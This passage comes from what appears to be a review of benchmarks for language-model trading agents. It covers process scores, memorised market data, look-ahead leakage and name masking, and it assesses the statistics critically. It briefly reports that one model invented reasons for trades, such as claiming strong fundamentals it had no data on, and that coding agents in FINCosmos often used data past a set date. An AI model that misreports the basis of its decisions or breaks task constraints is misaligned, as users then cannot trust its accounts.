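| GPT-5-mini, single | 50.3 | 1.76 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, committee | 47.4 | 2.31 | 24.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, single | 40.4 | 1.92 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, single | 39.9 | 1.20 | 12.6% |
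| DeepSeek-V3.1, single | 35.1 | 1.67 | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single | 32.3 | 1.75 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, committee | 30.7 | 9.82 | 13.1% |

The last row is a good reason to record more than returns. The Qwen committee would rank first on a leaderboard with a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, but it completed only 5 of its 26 decisions because it kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of space. Its reliability score was 0.19 out of 1.

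Qu and Chen put most weight on a gap between what agents wrote and what they did. In the year-long test, 58% of proposed trades went in the direction of the agent's signals, slightly better than a coin flip, but the judge rated the portfolios' coherence at only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the analysis called for less Tesla stock and the portfolio ended up with more. The two numbers measure different things, so the size of the difference between them is hard to interpret. The judge also scores the portfolio after an optimiser and the account's limits have changed it. Some of the incoherence comes from this software, so a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored its own analysis.

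### Do process scores predict results?

In Qu and Chen's table, the DeepSeek committee has the highest return and the second-best Sharpe ratio among the nine agents that completed the year. The rank correlation between process score and Sharpe ratio is 0.87. These figures appear to contradict the paper's conclusion that the agent with the best process isn't the one with the best returns, and its description of the committee as average on Sharpe ratio.

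This correlation is weaker support for process scores than it seems. The scores and results come from the same year, in which the S&P 500 rose 27%. Much of the correlation reflects the difference between committees and single agents, and two of the five scores aren't comparable between those designs. The correlation is 0.8 among the four committees and 0.5 among the five single agents, but with so few agents, neither figure is distinguishable from chance. To show that process scores predict results, scores from one period would have to match results from a later one.

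Process scores may also reward agents for behaving like conventional investors. An agent gets a higher acuity score if it buys stocks with good news, whether or not good news predicts returns. Qu and Chen acknowledge they haven't shown that it does, and in rta-bench-1 a stock's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next week. The judge is told to ignore profitability, so an agent that faithfully follows a bad theory can score well on coherence.

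Qu and Chen removed the news, economic data, memory, reflection and optimiser from the Gemini committee. The simplified version wrote about half as much analysis and considered half as many signals, but its Sharpe ratio was 2.52, compared with 2.26 for the full version. That difference is within the normal variation between runs. Qu and Chen argue that a rising market hid the value of the removed parts. Those parts may equally well make an agent look thorough without improving its decisions, and one good year isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

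KellyBench's rubric has somewhat better support, because Claude Opus lost less money when it could read the criteria. Scores for staking and risk limits also have a stronger basis than scores for following the news, since the harm from oversized bets follows from arithmetic, whichever signals work.

Process records are most convincing when they identify a fixable failure. In an 18-day test with simulated money and live prices, two of six newer models often left their portfolios unchanged when working as single agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash on nine days and MiniMax-M3 on eight. From returns alone, this would have looked like caution. The logs showed that Gemini had used up its tool calls before submitting a portfolio and that MiniMax had sent replies in an invalid format. Qu and Chen then changed the software to repair invalid replies and prompt the model again after a failure, and both models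 traded on each of the six remaining days. The researchers made several changes at once and had no control group, but the failures had been so common that coincidence is unlikely to explain the improvement.

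## Remembered markets and news that arrives too early

Detecting a modest trading edge can take years of returns, which a replay of past markets can supply in a few hours. A replay also lets researchers test every model, including ones that don't exist yet, on the same days. But if those days fall before a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, that data may include accounts of what happened.

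A live test avoids this problem, but it can't be repeated on the same days. A model released next year can't trade the 50 days of LiveTradeBench live. To compare it fairly with the older models, researchers would have to run them all on new days, assuming the older ones were still available.

Replaying only recent months, as StockBench did, is a compromise that leaves little data. Wang's 2026 replay ends on 11 November, and the latest training cutoff among the six models is in June. Only about four and a half months fall after all six cutoffs, and a Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard error of about 1.65. Stated cutoffs can also be wrong. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an audit in which 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the dates their developers gave. A benchmark that used those dates would still exclude the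 months the models remember, but it would also discard usable ones.

Forecasting tests also have to retire old questions, but can replace them much faster. ForecastBench, for example, gets a new set every two weeks. Replacing five years of prices in a trading test takes five years.

A replay can leak the future in two ways. The model's training data may include what happened, even if everything in its prompt is correctly dated. Or the harness may provide information too early, which could help even a model that was never trained on text about the period.

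### What models remember

Wang tested memory directly by asking models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving them any data. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that included zero (−0.05 to 0.55).

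Other models remembered less, with correlations for 2022 of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama model. A replay of 2022 could therefore favour some models over others, so ranking them doesn't remove the problem.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three older models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Answers about prices earned full credit if they were within 1% of the actual price and half credit if within 3%. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how stocks had reacted to events.

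Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk, even when told to disregard later events. Models trained only on earlier text didn't have this problem.

### Does remembering raise returns?

A model can remember a market without trading it better. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same data with and without company names, and its 20-day forecasts were no better with the names. Wang also compared 43 pairs of trading runs that differed only in whether the model could see real names and dates. The runs with real names and dates returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also had more market exposure in 38 of the 43 pairs, and there was no sign that the models picked better stocks.

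*Profit Mirage* gives the opposite impression. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five trading agents, all using GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 stocks in two six-month periods. The first was in 2021, before the model's October 2023 cutoff, and the second was in late 2024. The market rose by about 13.8% in the first and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period and their returns 50% to 72% lower.

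Memory may have inflated the earlier results, but this evidence for it is weak. A Sharpe ratio over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. A fall from 2 to 1 could easily be chance. The five agents also shared a model and traded the same two periods, so their results aren't independent.

Comparing results before and after a cutoff can also wrongly suggest that a model memorised the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that four leading models failed this check on questions that all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, which can legitimately help them predict events soon afterwards. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest alone can't separate this advantage from leakage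 or skill.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing prices with a random series. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same, which they take as proof that the agents were relying on memorized data. But an agent that nearly always answers "buy" would also give the same answer after most changes. Repeating the test on dates after the training cutoff would have shown how often predictions stay the same when the model could not have memorized the data.

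The paper's description of returns falling to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff also conflicts with its own results. From July 2024 to June 2025, three of the older agent systems it tested beat buy and hold on all six assets. One of them was TradingAgents, whose Sharpe ratio had fallen by 56% in the first experiment. These agents' gains didn't simply disappear, though one good year doesn't establish skill.

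A better way to measure the effect is to train a model only on text from before the test period. Ren and colleagues report that a strategy based on such a model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while strategies based on two models without this restriction reached 1.53 and 1.76. So at least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent performance was genuine. The share could be higher, because a model trained on less text may be less capable.

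### Twenty years and many more stocks

Published tests of trading agents have often covered a few well-known stocks for less than a year. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a framework called FINSABER to test two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024.

FinMem had reportedly gained 61.8% on Tesla over a six-month period. In a rerun of the same period, it gained 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, while Tesla's shares fell 20.5%. FinMem still did much better than buy and hold, but the size of its gain depended heavily on the details of the test.

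For the long test, Li, Kim and colleagues repeatedly chose new stocks from those in the S&P 500 at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. This avoids favoring companies now known to have done well. The table shows results for stocks chosen at random and for stocks chosen by strong past returns.

| | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stocks, yearly return | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
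| Random stocks, Sharpe ratio | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Past winners, yearly return | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Past winners, Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

FinAgent had the highest return on past winners, but buy and hold had a better Sharpe ratio in both cases. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's estimated alpha on past winners was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35, so the test was inconclusive about whether it had a useful edge there.

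Li, Kim and colleagues also conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The second conclusion is based on only one year, 2008, because they count a year as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, and no other year in the period met that threshold.

GPT-4o's training data may cover most of these 20 years. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because any leaked knowledge would have helped the agents, but prior knowledge can also hurt. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) reports that a strategy using GPT-3.5 to interpret headlines did better when company names were hidden, even in years covered by the model's training data. The model's knowledge of the companies interfered with its reading of the news, and this harm outweighed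 the benefit of knowing the future. An agent trading live would have the same problem, so it doesn't excuse the agents' poor results. FINSABER remains good evidence against these two agents, though not against newer models.

### Headlines published after the close

US stock markets normally close at 4 p.m. Suppose a stock closes at $80, the company raises its profit outlook at 4:05, and the stock opens at $83 the next morning. A backtest that matches news to prices by date treats the announcement as known on the first day and lets the strategy buy at $80. A real trader who bought at the next open would have paid $83.

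Wang measured this error with a simple trading rule. The rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline that the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and to bet against the stock after a miss or a cut. The table shows the average profit per trade on 2026 data, in basis points.

| | News matched by date, trades at the close | News replayed by publication time, trades at the next open |
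|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 | −6.7 |
| Headlines published after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

The 178 headlines published after the close account for the whole profit. If each of these headlines led to one of the 444 trades in the date-matched version, the other 266 trades lost about 16 basis points on average.

*When Alpha Disappears* found that trading at the same day's close made little difference on average, but its models didn't use news. This shortcut is much riskier with news, because a headline may come out after the close. In Wang's data, 39% of headlines with new earnings results did.

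Language-model agents gained much less from the error than the simple rule did. Wang let two models see the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next open, when the price had already reacted to the news. Over 18 pairs of runs, the agents' returns were 1.4 percentage points lower on average when they saw the headlines early, with an interval from −4.4 to +1.9. The agents also showed no measurable benefit from having headlines at all, since removing them changed returns by only −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7). An agent that used news well might gain more from seeing it early.

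Benchmark developers can test a harness for this kind of leak without calling the model again. Wang replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the model's recorded decisions. If anything in the model's prompts up to that day changes, the harness has leaked future information. To test the method, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs. The original check missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run, because the agents decided only every fifth day and none of the chosen days was a decision day. When Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 leaks. The check can't detect what the model remembers about the market from training, because that memory isn't in the prompt.

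The risk is greater when a model builds its own backtest. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to find data on the web and test an investor's strategy without using anything from after a set date. The agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of 120 sessions. Only 15 of those 25 kept to data from before the date, and 14 of the 15 also had no look-ahead in the backtest itself.

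### Hiding names and dates

KTD-FIN, the benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing*, is designed to make old data usable by hiding what it refers to, with four levels of masking. Models trade the 300 large Chinese stocks in the CSI 300 index using only prices, trading volumes and statistics calculated from them.

| Level | Stock appears as | Date appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Its real code | The real date |
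| Stock-blind | An alias, such as "asset_0006" | The real date |
| Date-blind | Its real code | A day number |
| Blinded | An alias | A day number |

A stock keeps its alias throughout a run but gets a new one in the next. When the model looks up a stock with a tool, the harness translates the alias into the real code, fetches the data and masks the reply. At the blinded level, the model therefore never sees a real name or date, but the price changes stay accurate.

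KTD-FIN also has three decision modes that give the model different amounts of information. The table shows the median returns of one model, Step-3.5-Flash, over ten periods of about two months each.

| Mode | What the model gets | Real names and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-only | A list of stocks and its own account | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Fixed-candidate | Price statistics for a preselected group of stocks | −3.61% | −3.76% |
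| Open-research | Six tools for finding and comparing stocks | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The first row isolates the effect of memory most clearly because the model had no market data. It still traded when given real names, and lost slightly, but with aliases it had no reason to prefer one stock to another and stayed in cash. In the other two modes, masking the names changed the median return by less than 0.3 percentage points.

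Masking had a clearer effect on the model's stated reasons. With real codes, it called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", although the data didn't mention the company's business. With names and dates hidden, it wrote about recent returns and volatility instead. With only names hidden, it sometimes wrote that an anonymous stock had strong fundamentals or a reasonable valuation, though it had no data on either. Because the model invented some of its explanations, a change in their wording is weak evidence that it chose trades differently.

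To check the masking, the KTD-FIN team gave ten models 200 masked examples and asked them to identify the stock and the date.

| Task | Best result by any model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the stock | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Include it in five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date it to within seven trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Include the stock in five guesses and get the date right | 1.5% | 0.0% |

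Several of the leading results are seven to ten times what guessing would achieve, though they are still low and the team describes them as close to the random baseline. An agent in the full benchmark may also have more evidence to work from, because it can follow the same alias for over two years, whereas each example in this test was a single snapshot. The masking hides most identities, but a model may still recognise some.

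### Ten models on masked stocks

In the main comparison, ten models used the research tools to trade the period from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Masking allowed all ten to trade the same 548 days despite their different training cutoffs.

KTD-FIN then splits each return into a common part, a style part and the remainder, called selection alpha. For each day, a regression across all the stocks estimates the common return and the returns to nine styles, such as momentum and volatility. If the common return is 0.5% and a portfolio's styles add 0.2%, but the portfolio gains only 0.4%, its selection alpha is −0.3%. This method uses each day's actual holdings, so it can account for changes in an agent's exposures, whereas Wang's regression assumes they are constant.

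| Model | Total return | Yearly turnover | Common return | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 32 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 14 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | 14 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 32 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | 44 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | 0 | | | |
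| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | 25 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | 101 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 73 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 100 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 85 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. They don't add up to the total return because the total is a median over repeated runs, while the three parts are averages. The difference is largest for GPT-5.5, whose parts add up to only 36.9 points.

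Five models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and it was barely above zero. All ten gained from the common return and from style, which explains why most of them made money. The models differ mainly in selection, which ranges over 78 points, compared with 13 for the common return and 17 for style.

Trading costs, as well as poor stock picking, may explain the large negative alphas. The four models with the worst alphas also traded the most. KTD-FIN charges 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, so a turnover of 100 costs about 10% of the account a year, or 22 points over the whole test. These costs are probably included in selection alpha, because for most models the three parts add up to roughly the account's actual return before compounding. If so, they could account for about a third of GLM-5.1's −61.9.

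The team also compared the language models with 18 conventional statistical models trained on earlier prices, 14 of which beat the index. The best of these returned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, but its largest drawdown was 7.4%, compared with Qwen's 24.5%.

### What masking takes away

Masking removes knowledge that a real trader would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) explains that the same announcement can mean deeper trouble at a struggling retailer and sensible cost control at a profitable technology company. A model that reads about "FIRM_1" may not be able to tell which kind of company it is. The loss should be smaller in KTD-FIN, where models get no news to interpret, but they still can't use what they know about a company's business.

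KTD-FIN compared named and masked runs for three other models over the same ten short periods. Median returns were lower with masking for all three, by 1.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 1.1 for Doubao and 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. Masking also more than tripled Claude's turnover, from 21 to 74. Returns could have been lower because the models lost the unfair advantage of remembering the period, lost useful knowledge about companies, or traded more. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

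Researchers could separate memory from useful knowledge by comparing named and masked runs on both sides of the training cutoff. Suppose names add 4 percentage points to a model's return before the cutoff and 1 point after it. Useful knowledge should help in both periods, so the extra 3 points would estimate the benefit from memory. Both periods should be close to the cutoff, because a model's knowledge of companies goes out of date, and long enough to measure the gap. Only one of KTD-FIN's ten short periods falls after Step-3.5-Flash's cutoff, which is too few for this comparison.
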